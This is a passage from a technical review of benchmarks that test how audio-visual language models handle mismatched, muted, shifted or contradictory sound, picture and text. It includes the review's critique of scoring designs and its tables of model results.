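Scores fall from matched to swapped clips partly because the swap removes a picture that helped the model name the sound. The wrong picture may also mislead the model. To separate these two effects, the researchers measured the score for the sound alone by replacing every frame with a black one.

Qwen2.5-Omni scored 33.7% on the sound question with black frames. Its loss of 21.4 points therefore divides as follows:

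$$\underbrace{46.6 - 33.7}_{\text{help withdrawn: } 12.9} \; + \; \underbrace{33.7 - 25.2}_{\text{harm from the wrong picture: } 8.5}$$

More than half of the loss came from no longer having the right picture, which isn't hallucination. Qwen3-Omni scored 44.7% with black frames, so by the same calculation it lost 12.7 points from not having the right picture and 30.1 points from having the wrong one. The wrong picture did far more damage to this newer model. Black frames are an unusual input and may themselves lower a model's score, in which case these figures understate the damage from the wrong picture.

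The same calculation works for the picture question, with silence in place of black frames. Qwen2.5-Omni scored 76.7% on matched clips, 71.5% with the sound removed and 58.7% with the wrong sound, so the wrong sound lowered its score by 12.8 points compared with silence. This drop is larger than the one the wrong picture caused on the sound question, so simple visual dominance doesn't explain Qwen2.5-Omni's errors on these clips.

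The researchers also asked the sound question about silent clips, counting the class of the missing soundtrack as correct. In the text, they report scores of 46.6% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 59.2% for Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite on these clips, but their results table lists the same figures for matched clips with sound. A separate table lists 54.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni with the sound removed, so according to the two tables, it named the "right" sound more often when the clip was silent than when the sound was playing.

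This effect was much larger in two Gemini models. Without sound, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 60.4% to 95.6% and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 57.2% to 91.8%. The researchers conclude that these models answer mainly from the picture. That describes the silent clips well but doesn't fully explain the matched ones, because a model that ignored the soundtrack would score the same with or without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35 points lower with the correct sound, so it was using the soundtrack and often misinterpreting it. Elsewhere in the paper, the researchers suspect that the models' scores collapse on swapped clips more because of their weak grasp of sound than because they prefer the picture.

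### Two weaknesses in the design

In the silent condition, every option names a sound and none is correct. A model forced to choose can reasonably pick the sound that the visible object usually makes, and a person would probably do the same. High scores in this condition therefore show that a model can infer a sound from a picture, but not that it hallucinated one.

The researchers therefore repeated the test with "None of the above" added to the list. On silent clips, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose it 1.1% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 3.8%, Qwen2.5-Omni 9.9% and Qwen3-Omni 11.7%. (The preprint's table labels the 3.8% row Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the other scores in that row are those of 2.5 Pro.) These low rates are much better evidence of video-driven audio hallucination, because the models could now reject the other options and rarely did. ChatBridge, one of the weakest models on the main test, chose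 "None of the above" most often, at 37.7%.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was far more likely to answer "None of the above" when the picture was missing. It did so for 47.4% of picture questions asked with black frames and the original sound. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so for only 3.0%, so it named objects from their sounds about as readily as it named sounds from the sight of their sources.

The other weakness is that Qwen2.5-Omni helped choose the clips and was then tested on them. This should favour it, since clips were dropped if it failed to confirm their object or sound. It still trailed the Gemini models by a wide margin on the picture question, so the bias can't explain that result. However, its lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro on swapped sound is about one clip, which is too small to be meaningful.

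The filtering was also less strict than it looks. A clip passed only if Qwen2.5-Omni, given the audio with black frames, answered yes when asked whether the sound was clearly audible. Yet when given the same black frames and a list of classes, the model picked the right sound for only a third of the clips that survived. Much of the benchmark's quality is due to the human reviewers, who rejected 444 of the 1,102 clips the model had approved, or 40%.

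Asking Qwen2.5-Omni to think step by step before answering raised its score on swapped sound from 25.2% to 31.2% but lowered its score on matched pictures from 76.7% to 66.2%. The researchers suggest that describing both streams while reasoning confuses the model.

### A false caption as a third source of conflict

In another MMA-Bench test, the picture and sound match, but a false caption precedes the question, such as "Video_caption: Vehicle." for a clip without a vehicle. Qwen2.5-Omni's score fell from 76.7% to 37.8% on questions about the picture and from 46.6% to 12.0% on questions about the sound. Both drops were larger than those from swapping the soundtrack.

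Extra text alone doesn't account for this. Qwen2.5-Omni lost 13 points on the picture and 12 on the sound when the researchers added 10,000 random tokens after the question, but it lost 39 and 35 when they added a caption of a few words.

The false caption affected stronger models less on the picture question. It lowered accuracy by 0.6 points for Qwen3-Omni and 1.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 16.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. All the models lost accuracy on the sound question. This is consistent with the suspicion that they recognize sounds poorly, since a model that can't identify a sound reliably would probably depend more on the caption.

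Following a caption is also less clearly a mistake than following the wrong stream, because the caption comes from the user and captions are normally true. A person who heard an unclear rumble with the caption "vehicle" would probably say "vehicle". This doesn't excuse Qwen2.5-Omni's errors on the picture question, where the evidence was clearly visible.

### When one, two or all three inputs disagree

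*Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark* (Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez, March 2026) presents OMD-Bench, a benchmark designed with text as a third input, equal to video and sound. It is built around 27 things, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar. People could recognise each one at least 93% of the time from the video alone, the sound alone or a written passage alone.

At first, all three inputs depict the same thing. The researchers then replace one, two or all three with material about something else. Each of the 255 questions comes with eight combinations of intact and replaced inputs, and each combination has two versions (real recordings and AI-generated material), which makes 4,080 items.

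Each question requires the model to recognize something and know a fact about it, such as how many strings a guitar has. There are five options: the right answer, three answers that would be right for other things, and an option to abstain. Al Nazi and colleagues tested ten models. The table shows the models' average accuracy on the AI-generated version, without step-by-step reasoning.

| Inputs replaced | Inputs still intact | Average accuracy (%) |
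|---|---|---|
| None | All | 90.0 |
| Sound | Video and text | 89.3 |
| Video | Sound and text | 83.9 |
| Text | Video and sound | 70.5 |
| Video and sound | Text | 79.6 |
| Sound and text | Video | 68.7 |
| Video and text | Sound | 36.4 |
| All | None | 52.6 |

Replacing the sound made almost no difference, while replacing the text lowered scores by nearly 20 points. Ignoring the sound is a fault in MMA-Bench but not here, because these questions don't refer to a particular stream, and when only the sound is wrong, the video and text still agree. Replacing the text is more revealing because the video and sound then agree and should outweigh the text, but the models often followed the text anyway. Al Nazi and colleagues acknowledge that their written passages may carry more information than the clips.

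### When should a model decline to answer?

When all three inputs were replaced, human annotators judged that abstaining was correct for about 98% of items. Models abstained less often, with Gemini 2.0 abstaining on 81.4% of these items, Gemini 2.5 on 59.6% and VideoLLaMA2 on 14.9%.

When two of the three inputs were replaced, the annotators considered abstaining correct on only 1.2% of items, whereas Gemini 2.0 abstained on 43.8%. Al Nazi and colleagues call this over-abstention, but their answer key is debatable here. If the video shows a dog, the sound is a bell and the text describes a guitar, there is no way to tell from the inputs which one is intact. The annotators could presumably tell from the answer options if those matched only one of the three.

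The researchers' own check supports this reading. When two versions of Qwen3-Omni answered without being given answer options, accuracy fell from about 66% with all inputs intact to about 6% with two inputs replaced. Declining to answer in this situation may be more sensible than the scoring suggests.

This matters for the benchmark's summary score, the abstention calibration error. It is the average gap between a model's abstention rate and the annotators', taken over zero, one, two and three replaced inputs:

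$$\text{ACE} = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{k=0}^{3} \left|\text{Abs}_k - \text{Abs}^*_k\right|$$

Here $\text{Abs}_k$ is the model's abstention rate with $k$ inputs replaced, and $\text{Abs}^*_k$ is the annotators' rate. For Gemini 2.0 the four gaps are 7.5, 18.2, 42.6 and 16.2 points, which average 21.1. VideoLLaMA2 has nearly the same average, 22.4, but its gaps are tiny except for the last, which is 82.7. Gemini 2.0 abstains too readily by a disputable standard, while VideoLLaMA2 answers almost everything, including questions that have no answer.

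The models' confidence hardly reflected the conflicts. Al Nazi and colleagues measured confidence for eight of the models as the probability each gave its chosen option. As the number of replaced inputs rose from zero to three, Gemini 2.5's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 60.0%, but its average confidence fell only from 99.7% to 96.9%. A model can be rightly confident in abstaining, but with three inputs replaced, Gemini 2.5's confidence was far above its accuracy.

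Step-by-step reasoning lowered Gemini 2.0's abstention rate from 81.4% to 50.8% when all three inputs were replaced, and from 43.8% to 24.2% when two were replaced.

### The trust-bias score

None of these accuracy figures says what the wrong answers were. In the sound question for a swapped clip, a wrong answer may name the visible object or something that is in neither stream. Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Modality Fault Lines*, count the two separately. For text, picture and sound in turn, they define a trust-bias score:

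$$T_m = \frac{\text{mismatched cases in which the answer follows input } m}{\text{all mismatched cases}}$$

Suppose researchers swap the soundtracks of 50 clips and ask what can be heard. The model names the visible object 31 times, the actual sound 12 times and something else 7 times. Then

$$T_{\text{picture}} = \frac{31}{50} = 0.62 \qquad T_{\text{sound}} = \frac{12}{50} = 0.24$$

and the remaining 0.14 followed neither. Accuracy on this question would be 24%, and it would still be 24% if all 38 wrong answers had been random. Only $T_{\text{picture}}$ shows that most of them came from the picture. The score has to be read together with the question, though. If the researchers had asked what can be seen, 0.62 would be the model's accuracy.

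On MMA-Bench's sound question, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had a $T_{\text{sound}}$ of 0.04, but its $T_{\text{picture}}$ could be anything up to 0.96. The comparison with matched clips suggests that $T_{\text{picture}}$ was high but doesn't measure it directly.

Kang and colleagues also vary how they choose the replacement soundtrack. A random swap might pair a video of a dog with the sound of a church bell, while a swap within the same category might use the sound of a cat. A third kind of swap takes the soundtrack from a clip with the same answer, as a check against clues in the answer labels.

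Comparing the first two kinds can help show whether a model has trouble telling sounds apart or disregards sound. For example, a model might have a $T_{\text{picture}}$ on sound questions of 0.3 for random swaps and 0.7 for swaps within a category. It can evidently tell a bell from a bark, but it relies on the picture when the sounds are similar. A model that scored 0.7 on both would seem to make little use of the sound. MMA-Bench takes its soundtracks from any other class, so its single score mixes easy and hard conflicts.

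In a study published in August 2026, Kang and colleagues found that models followed the conflicting input at substantially different rates depending on whether it was text, picture or sound. This was only a side experiment. The main tests, which covered 273 questions and 14 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, damaged the inputs rather than replacing them. At the heaviest setting, visual noise lowered accuracy by 11.4 points on average, deleting words by 11.3 and silencing part of the soundtrack by 7.5.

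One result from those tests again points to a strong reliance on text. When the picture was very noisy, all 14 models scored 0.5 to 3.6 points lower with 30% of the words deleted than with 70% deleted, the opposite of what one would expect. Kang and colleagues suggest that models rely on the text while it looks mostly intact and switch to the picture once it is obviously broken, though they note that accuracy alone can't confirm this.

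They also report that a damaged soundtrack lowered accuracy more than having no soundtrack, by 2.7 points on average and in every model. But in their detailed results, only 12 of the 14 models did worse with a damaged soundtrack than with no sound, even when each model is judged on the kind of heavy damage that hurt it most. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better.

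## Muted, swapped and delayed sound: whether the model notices

The questions in MMA-Bench cover what a model sees and what it hears, but not whether the two belong together. A model could correctly name the church bell on screen and the dog on the soundtrack and still treat the clip as an ordinary recording. Other tests use clips whose sound is missing, taken from another video or out of sync with the picture, and check whether the model reports a problem.

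### Three edits to accident videos

Wen and colleagues built THUD, a test of this kind, from Oops, a collection of videos in which people slip, crash on skis or break things. The picture suggests a specific sound, so anyone who sees a skateboarder hit concrete expects a thud, even if the soundtrack has none.

If $x$ is the picture and $a$ the soundtrack, the three edits are

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Shift:}\quad & (x, a) \to (x, a^{+\Delta}) \\
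\text{Mute:}\quad & (x, a) \to (x, \varnothing) \\
\text{Swap:}\quad & (x, a) \to (x, a')
\end{aligned}
$$

Here $\Delta$ is the shift in seconds (negative if the sound is early, positive if late), $\varnothing$ is silence and $a'$ is another video's soundtrack. None of the three edits changes the picture. THUD's main test shifts the sound about two seconds earlier or later.

A shifted clip has a clear right answer only if the event and its sound both happen at a definite moment. Gemini estimated both times in each video. GPT and Claude then located the visible event in a series of frames, and people checked the time of the sound. A clip passed automatically if the estimates agreed to within 0.8 seconds for the picture and 0.5 seconds for the sound, and the researchers reviewed the rest by hand. They also discarded swaps in which the new soundtrack was obviously unrelated to the picture or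 too similar to the old one. Gemini was one of the models tested, so the choice of clips may favour it slightly.

The unedited videos serve as control clips. The prompts and the right answers are as follows:

| Edit | Prompt | Right answer for the edited clip | Right answer for the control clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mute | "Describe the audio you hear in this video." | There is no sound | Anything that accepts there is sound |
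| Swap | "Describe what you see in the video and what you hear in the audio." | The sound doesn't match the picture | Anything that treats the two as matching |
| Shift | A request to say whether sound and picture are synchronised and, if not, which comes first and by how much | The sound is early, or the sound is late | They are synchronised |

Models answer in their own words, and GPT-5.4 sorts the answers into categories such as "muted", "mismatched" and "synced". It receives the answer and a note on how the researchers edited the soundtrack, but not the video. When an answer about a muted or swapped clip is unclear, GPT-5.4 must record it as "synced", which counts as a failure.

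### Scores on edited and unedited clips

Wen and colleagues report results for six models. They left out GPT-5.5 because the interface they used did not give it the soundtrack. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Sound present: unedited | Sound present: muted | Sound matches: unedited | Sound matches: swapped | Timing: unedited | Timing: shifted | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
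| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 | 54.9 | 46.5 | 56.8 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 80.7 |
| Nemotron-3-Omni | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 | 35.9 | 26.8 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 77.3 |
| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 49.8 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 78.4 |

The last column is the average drop from unedited to edited clips. For Gemini it is

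$$\frac{(54.9-46.5)+(100.0-13.4)+(93.6-18.3)}{3} = \frac{8.4+86.6+75.3}{3} \approx 56.8$$

Nearly all of Gemini's gap comes from muted and swapped clips. The average gap can also make a weak model look better than it is, since a model that got everything wrong would have a gap of zero. Nemotron has the smallest gap of the six, partly because its score on unedited clips was so low that it had less room to fall.

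Adding the two scores, as with perception accuracy and hallucination resistance, is more informative. A model that claims silence equally often whatever the clip contains can't total more than 100 on unedited and muted clips. Ming-Omni totals 150.6, so it can clearly tell silence from sound. MiniCPM-o reaches 119.0, Gemini 113.4 and MiMo 101.4, while Qwen3-Omni and Nemotron fall below 100. The totals for swaps are all close to 100, from 100.7 for MiniCPM-o to 112.7 for Qwen3-Omni. Qwen3-Omni has the best score on swapped clips but gets a quarter of the unedited ones wrong.

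### Why inventing sounds is more common than denying them

Gemini failed to report silence in 86.6% of the muted clips, but it never wrongly described an unedited clip as silent. MiniCPM-o showed the same pattern. Wen and colleagues found that, in tests of both muted and swapped sound, the models accepted sounds that weren't there or didn't belong but rarely rejected real ones.

This is probably because describing a plausible sound is almost always right for ordinary videos. The control clips are also ordinary videos, so Gemini's 100% on them isn't evidence that it hears well. GPT-5.4 can't check the answer against the soundtrack, so even a description of the wrong sound would earn the point.

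The asymmetry is less uniform than the paper suggests. According to its text, every model invented sound on more than 63% of muted clips, but Ming-Omni correctly reported silence on 54.9% of them, so it can have invented sound on at most 45.1%. Nemotron also failed on about a third of the unedited clips in the same test. Some of those failures may be answers that described only the picture, a behavior that Wen and colleagues count separately.

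### What the prompts presuppose

The prompt "Describe the audio you hear" implies that there is something to hear. A model trained to be helpful may answer as if there is, much as the models tested on Seth and colleagues' first-person videos answered as if music were playing when asked where it came from. Wen and colleagues chose an open wording to avoid revealing the edit, and they report no scores for a prompt that mentions possible silence.

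The prompt doesn't force the error, since Ming-Omni received the same one and reported silence more than half the time. Results with other wordings also suggest that the problem isn't limited to this prompt. On MMA-Bench's silent clips, the Gemini and Qwen models rarely chose "None of the above" even when it was among the options. *Senses Wide Shut* (2026) tests whether models reject a question containing a false detail about the sound or the picture. None of its six variations, which included changes to the prompt, fixed the models' failure to notice the false detail.

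The picture may not cause all of the invented sounds. *MECAT* (2025), an audio-only benchmark, asks models to describe the speech in two recordings that have none. For one of them, Qwen3-Omni reported a person speaking, and Qwen2.5-Omni quoted a sentence, "I'm going to go ahead and do that." A newer version, Qwen3-Omni-Flash-1201, correctly found no speech in either. Two recordings are very little evidence, but they show that a model can invent a sound with no picture to suggest it. THUD cannot show how often this happens because it has no clips with both a silent soundtrack and a blank picture.

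The prompt for swapped clips has a different weakness. One of Wen and colleagues' training examples pairs a video of an optics demonstration with a soundtrack explaining how to use a centrifuge. A model might answer that a hand is shining a phone light past a pen while a narrator talks about a centrifuge. That answer is accurate and contains no hallucination, but it could well count as a failure, because GPT-5.4 is supposed to answer "mismatched" only if the model says that the sound doesn't fit or expresses some doubt about it.

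Gemini's 18.3% on swapped clips therefore measures how often it volunteered a comment on the mismatch. It may have heard the new soundtrack correctly more often than that. Many real videos have added music or a voice-over, and a person asked to describe one wouldn't necessarily mention that the sound was added. The muted clips are better evidence of hallucination, because any sound a model describes in them doesn't exist.

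### One silent instrument in an ensemble

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gave models a much stronger hint in *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*. Their benchmark, AV-ConfuseBench, includes 39 videos of several instruments playing together. The researchers silenced one instrument at a time and wrote 73 questions. Each prompt begins with the statement that "some instrument sound is muted" and then asks whether a particular instrument, always the silenced one, can be heard, so the right answer is always no.

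A second part of the benchmark replaces the background sound of 20 videos with each of five sounds: wind, birdsong, rain, an electric drill and thunder. This makes 100 test items. The tested model has to describe the picture and the sound, and a language model rates each description separately from 0 to 5.

| Model | Silenced instrument: correct (%) | Altered background: sound (0–5) | Altered background: picture (0–5) |
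|---|---|---|---|
| VideoLLaMA2 | 2.7 | 0.88 | 3.88 |
| Baichuan-Omni | 5.5 | 1.12 | 4.07 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 9.6 | 1.02 | 4.32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.8 | 2.24 | 4.78 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.5 | 2.83 | 4.66 |

Telling the three open models that an instrument was missing helped little, and they still answered yes more than 90% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro did far better, but its exact score is uncertain because Ye and colleagues give its error rate as 31.5% (23 wrong answers out of 73) in their table and 38.36% (28 out of 73) in their text.

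The correct answer to every question in the test is no, so a model that always said no would get 100%. A low score could come from visual dominance or from a bias towards saying yes, and the test can't separate the two. Gemini 2.5 Pro may have done well partly because the hint made it more likely to say no.

But yes-bias alone probably doesn't explain the lowest score. VideoLLaMA2 denied most of the absent sounds in AVHBench but only 2.7% here. This listening task is harder because the model has to notice that the cello is missing while similar instruments keep playing. It is also difficult to remove one instrument cleanly from a recording, and a faint trace of it could make "yes" a more reasonable answer. THUD's muted clips, which contain no sound at all, should be much easier.

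In the second part of the benchmark, a model can get full marks without noticing that anything is wrong, as long as it describes the drill or the thunder correctly. This avoids the problem with THUD's prompt for swapped clips. All five models still described the picture far better than the sound. Ye and colleagues don't give ratings for the same videos with their original sound, so part of the difference may be because the models describe sound poorly in general. The ratings also don't distinguish between leaving out the drill and inventing a guitar.

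### Sound that comes too early or too late

In THUD's timing test, Qwen3-Omni correctly answered "synchronised" for every unedited clip, but it also gave that answer for 98% of the shifted clips. Its perfect score on the unedited clips is therefore not good evidence that it can judge timing.

Each video appears in the timing test three times, once in sync, once with the sound late and once with it early. A model that always answers "synchronised" will therefore get a third of the clips right. Qwen3-Omni's overall accuracy was

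$$\frac{100.0 + 1.4 + 1.4}{3} \approx 34.3$$

or one point better. The same calculation gives 49.3% for Gemini, 37.1% for MiniCPM-o and between 29% and 32% for the other three. Only Gemini was clearly better than guessing, although on unedited clips alone it would have ranked fourth of the six. Even when models noticed a shift, they got its direction wrong about half the time.

Two seconds is a short interval for a model that receives one frame per second, the default for Gemini. Wen and colleagues therefore also tried offsets of different sizes on videos from VGGSoundSync, an existing synchronisation test. Gemini did better as the offset grew, as expected if it was comparing the time of the event with the time of the sound. Qwen3-Omni and MiniCPM-o did badly at every offset, even large ones that should be easy to notice.

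*AVTrace* (Zhang, Mahendra and colleagues, 2026) found much the same with a yes-or-no question about whether the sound and picture were in sync. Of its 1,000 test clips, 444 were in sync. The other 556 had shifted sound, or had audio or video from elsewhere spliced in. Answering "no" every time would score 55.6%, but the five open models scored between 41.4% and 49.7%.

A model that always answered "yes" would score 44.4%. Qwen3-Omni scored 43.5%, with 2.4% of its answers unusable. MiniCPM-o 4.5 and the small version of Qwen2.5-Omni both scored 41.4%, with about 8% unusable. All three scores are within a point of what a model would get by answering "yes" whenever it gave a usable answer. Other combinations of answers could produce the same scores, but a constant "yes" would fit Qwen3-Omni's behaviour on THUD. The remaining two models received only the first 30 seconds of each clip, so they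 can't have detected any later edits.

The researchers also retrained one of these models, Google's Gemma 4, which raised its score from 46.9% to 57.6%. The model is unlikely to have improved by closely comparing the timing of sound and picture, because on a separate set of clips the retrained version judged synchronisation better with one frame every eight seconds (61.6%) than with one every second (57.4%).

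### Using the timing without commenting on it

A model might use timing to work out an answer even if it never remarks that the sound is late. *DAVE*, a benchmark by Radevski, Popordanoska and colleagues (2025), tests this with first-person videos showing four actions in a row. The researchers add an unrelated sound, such as a siren, during one of the actions and ask which action coincides with it. Answering requires both the sound and the picture. The options also include "none of the above", which is correct in a separate set of questions about absent sounds.

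In *Modality-Shift Contrastive Decoding for Temporally Grounded Audio-Visual Understanding*, Jeong, Kim and Ro (2026) moved the soundtracks of these videos by 4, 8 or 16 seconds so that the added sound fell on a different action. Depending on the size of the shift, OmniVinci, the open model they tested, gave the new correct answer in 22.7% to 29.4% of cases and the old one in 34.3% to 38.0%. Guessing among the five options would give each answer 20% of the time.

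The preference for the old answer is odd, because the model receives only the shifted version and a siren has no natural link to opening a drawer. Jeong and colleagues reasonably take the result as a sign that the model is not very sensitive to timing, but the preference may come from how *DAVE* places its sounds. It adds them only to actions that last at least 3.5 seconds, so a model that ignored the timing and chose a long, prominent action would pick the old answer more often than the new one.

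Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SyncRA*, designed a test that such a preference can't pass. They took 100 videos and chose four spoken phrases in each, all from different stretches of the video. The question is which of four scenes is visible while a phrase is being spoken, for instance "heart failure". A model answers it for four versions of the video:

- In the original, the phrase accompanies its own scene.
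- In the second version, the researchers exchange stretches of the soundtrack, so the phrase accompanies another scene.
- In the third, they exchange the matching stretches of picture, which also changes the right answer.
- In the fourth, they exchange both, which restores the original pairing at a different point in the video.

A phrase counts as correct only if the model gets all four versions right. A model that always chooses the same scene scores zero, and random guessing scores $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%. MiniCPM-o 4.5 scored 35.5%, Qwen3-Omni 13.25%, Qwen2.5-Omni 2.25% and Nemotron 0.5%.

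The scoring is strict. A model that got each version right 77% of the time, with independent errors, would get all four right about 35% of the time. MiniCPM-o's result is quite good for a model that recognised only 13.7% of THUD's shifted clips. It can apparently match speech to a scene when a question requires it, yet still label a misplaced thud as synchronised. The tasks also differ in that a scene lasts for a while, which makes it easier to match than the instant of a fall.

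### Finding and explaining mismatches in long videos

In *AVID*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask the model directly whether a video contains a mismatch. Their prompt lists eight kinds, with examples. The model must then name the mismatch's kind or locate it, and explain it.

The benchmark starts from YouTube videos whose sound and picture belong together. Programs that detect speech and faces divide each video into passages with a visible speaker, passages with a voice-over and passages without speech. Gemini 3.1 Pro then chooses which passages to alter and how, from the following list:

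| Passage | Mismatch | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| Visible speaker | Timing | The sound comes 0.5 to 3 seconds early or late |
| Visible speaker | Lip movement | A synthetic voice speaks different words |
| Visible speaker | Voice | The voice suggests a different age or sex |
| Visible speaker | Volume | The voice grows louder or fainter though the speaker stays still |
| Voice-over | Meaning | The narration contradicts the picture, such as talk of phones over a shot of food |
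| Voice-over | Background | The background sound belongs to another place, such as bar music in an office |
| No speech | Mood | The music doesn't suit the scene, such as cheerful music at a funeral |
| No speech | Background sound | The sound comes from another setting, such as city traffic in a forest |

This produced 11,200 long videos, averaging almost four minutes, and 78,722 short clips of about 15 seconds. People reviewed Gemini's plans and checked the finished videos. In a sample of 300 videos, three annotators agreed closely on which ones contained a mismatch (Cohen's kappa was 0.85, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). Their agreement may depend partly on knowing the list, since a film-maker might well play cheerful music over a funeral on purpose.

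Chen and colleagues score locations by dividing the time the predicted and actual passages share by the total time they cover. If the mismatch lasts from second 10 to second 20 and the model predicts seconds 15 to 25, the two passages share 5 of the 15 seconds they cover, for an overlap of 0.33. The table gives all results in percent. AVID-Qwen is Qwen3-Omni after training on other videos from the benchmark.

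| Model | Clips: mismatch or not | Clips: kind of mismatch | Long videos: mismatch or not | Long videos: average overlap | Long videos: overlap of at least 0.5 | Long videos: overlap of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.7 | 57.1 | 84.9 | 26.2 | 28.1 | 25.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.2 | 56.4 | 81.6 | 24.3 | 25.9 | 23.8 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | 60.5 | 53.6 | 63.9 | 19.5 | 22.2 | 18.9 |
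| Qwen3-Omni | 52.6 | 55.0 | 75.3 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 4.9 |
| OLA | 48.1 | 7.9 | 59.3 | 8.8 | 7.1 | 2.8 |
| ARC-Hunyuan-Video | 41.6 | 11.1 | 52.3 | 6.4 | 6.2 | 2.8 |
| Video-SALMONN 2 (7B) | 49.9 | 50.0 | 25.1 | 13.8 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| AVID-Qwen | 61.3 | 55.5 | 78.2 | 36.1 | 39.2 | 19.1 |

Half of the short clips contain a mismatch, so guessing scores 50% on them. Three quarters of the long videos contain one, so always answering yes scores 75% there. Qwen3-Omni scored 75.3% on the long videos, about the same as always answering yes. Video-SALMONN 2 almost always answered no, which gives about 25% on the long videos and 50% on the clips. Its scores for identifying the kind and location of a mismatch mean little, because Chen and colleagues calculate these only for mismatches that a model has detected, and it detected few.

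Asking directly seems to help Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its accuracy was 56.0% on THUD, if swapped and unedited clips count equally, and 69.7% on AVID. Qwen3-Omni didn't benefit, with 56.4% on THUD and 52.6% on AVID. The comparison is rough because AVID includes subtler edits than a swap, such as a changed voice. Qwen3-Omni mainly recognised wrong background sounds and narration that contradicted the picture.

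### What training on AVID changed

Chen and colleagues trained AVID-Qwen on the short clips and then on the long videos. Training on clips alone lowered accuracy on long videos from 75.3% to 62.5%, and training on long videos alone improved the model's ability to locate mismatches less than training on both did.

The finished model, AVID-Qwen, improved most at locating mismatches. Its average overlap rose from 9.1% to 36.1%, well above Gemini 3.1 Pro's 26.2%. But Gemini did better on the strictest measure, with 25.4% of passages at an overlap of 0.7 or more, compared with 19.1% for AVID-Qwen. AVID-Qwen therefore finds more of the mismatches than Gemini, but locates them less precisely.

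The model improved less at telling whether there was a mismatch at all. On long videos its score rose three points, to three points above what always answering yes would score. On short clips it rose either 8.7 or 5.6 points, because the paper gives the original Qwen3-Omni's score as 52.6% in one table and 55.7% in another. The model hardly improved at naming the kind of mismatch.

Its explanations scored much higher than before, but the measures mostly count words and phrases shared with a reference explanation. BLEU-4, which counts matching sequences of up to four words, rose from 2.2 to 6.2 on the clips. Training on explanations written in the same style would raise this score even if it didn't improve the model's understanding of the mismatches.

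AVID-Qwen may also have benefited from the way the videos were edited. The training and test videos went through the same tools, including a speech synthesiser and a program that separates voices from background sound. These tools can leave faint traces in the audio, which a model could learn to locate without comparing sound and picture. Chen and colleagues criticise earlier deepfake datasets for allowing this kind of shortcut. Testing AVID-Qwen on the edited soundtracks without the picture would show how much of its improvement depends on the shortcut.

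## Speech that contradicts the picture

Speech can contradict the picture because a speaker can make a claim that the picture shows to be wrong. In one of the AVID videos by Chen and colleagues, a para-athlete cycles, runs and comes out of the water during a triathlon while a chef explains a recipe. The chef's words are unrelated to the triathlon but don't contradict it. A narrator who said that the athlete was rowing would contradict it. A bark can't contradict the picture in this way, because the dog may be out of view.

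Speech can therefore mislead a model in two ways. The model may report something as visible because a speaker mentioned it, or it may repeat a speaker's false explanation of something on screen. SVHalluc mainly tests for the first mistake, and C³PO includes many cases of the second.

### How SVHalluc builds its questions

Zhang and colleagues presented the SVHalluc benchmark at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2026. Its clips come from YouCook2, a collection of cooking videos in which the narration mostly describes what the cook is doing. It has 2,405 questions in six tasks. Three tasks are semantic, about whether the words fit what is on screen, and three are temporal, about when the narrated event happens.

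| Task | What the model has to decide | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Scene | Whether the speech describes the events in the video | 444 |
| Object | Whether a named object is visible | 444 |
| Event | Whether a named event is visible | 534 |
| Same time | Whether the narrated event happens while the person is speaking | 368 |
| Order | Whether the narrated event is past, present or future | 276 |
| Current action | Which of three actions is visible while the person is speaking | 339 |

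For the scene task, the researchers kept the original narration in half of the clips and replaced it with narration from another cooking video in the rest. For the object task, a GPT model listed the visible objects and those the speaker only mentions. Questions about the objects that are only mentioned have "no" as the correct answer. In the event task, each false event combines an action from one stream, audio or video, with an object from the other.

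In one of Zhang and colleagues' clips, a speaker says that the shrimp should be golden and crispy and then drain on a paper towel, while the picture shows burger patties. Questions include whether shrimp are visible and whether someone is placing burger patties on a paper towel. The second question combines the patties in the picture with the paper towel in the speech, so a model that mixes the two streams will say yes.

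The temporal tasks use YouCook2's start and end times for each cooking step. In one example, the cook talks about simmering a sauce until it reduces by half while doing something else. The options for the current action are placing basil leaves on a pizza, cooking the sauce in a pan and spreading tomato sauce on dough. Cooking the sauce is the wrong answer that a model might choose if it relied on the speech.

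### Scores on the semantic tasks

Zhang and colleagues report accuracy and perception accuracy (PA). The right answer is "yes" for half of the questions in each task, so hallucination resistance (HR) equals (2 × accuracy) − PA. The table gives PA and HR in percent.

| Model | Scene: PA | Scene: HR | Object: PA | Object: HR | Event: PA | Event: HR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97 | 90 | 96 | 76 | 93 | 64 |
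| Qwen3-Omni | 100 | 10 | 97 | 62 | 100 | 49 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 86 | 69 | 87 | 75 | 99 | 45 |
| video-SALMONN 2 | 20 | 88 | 80 | 79 | 95 | 50 |
| VideoLLaMA2 | 100 | 0 | 95 | 40 | 97 | 49 |
| video-SALMONN | 99 | 5 | 96 | 4 | 95 | 27 |

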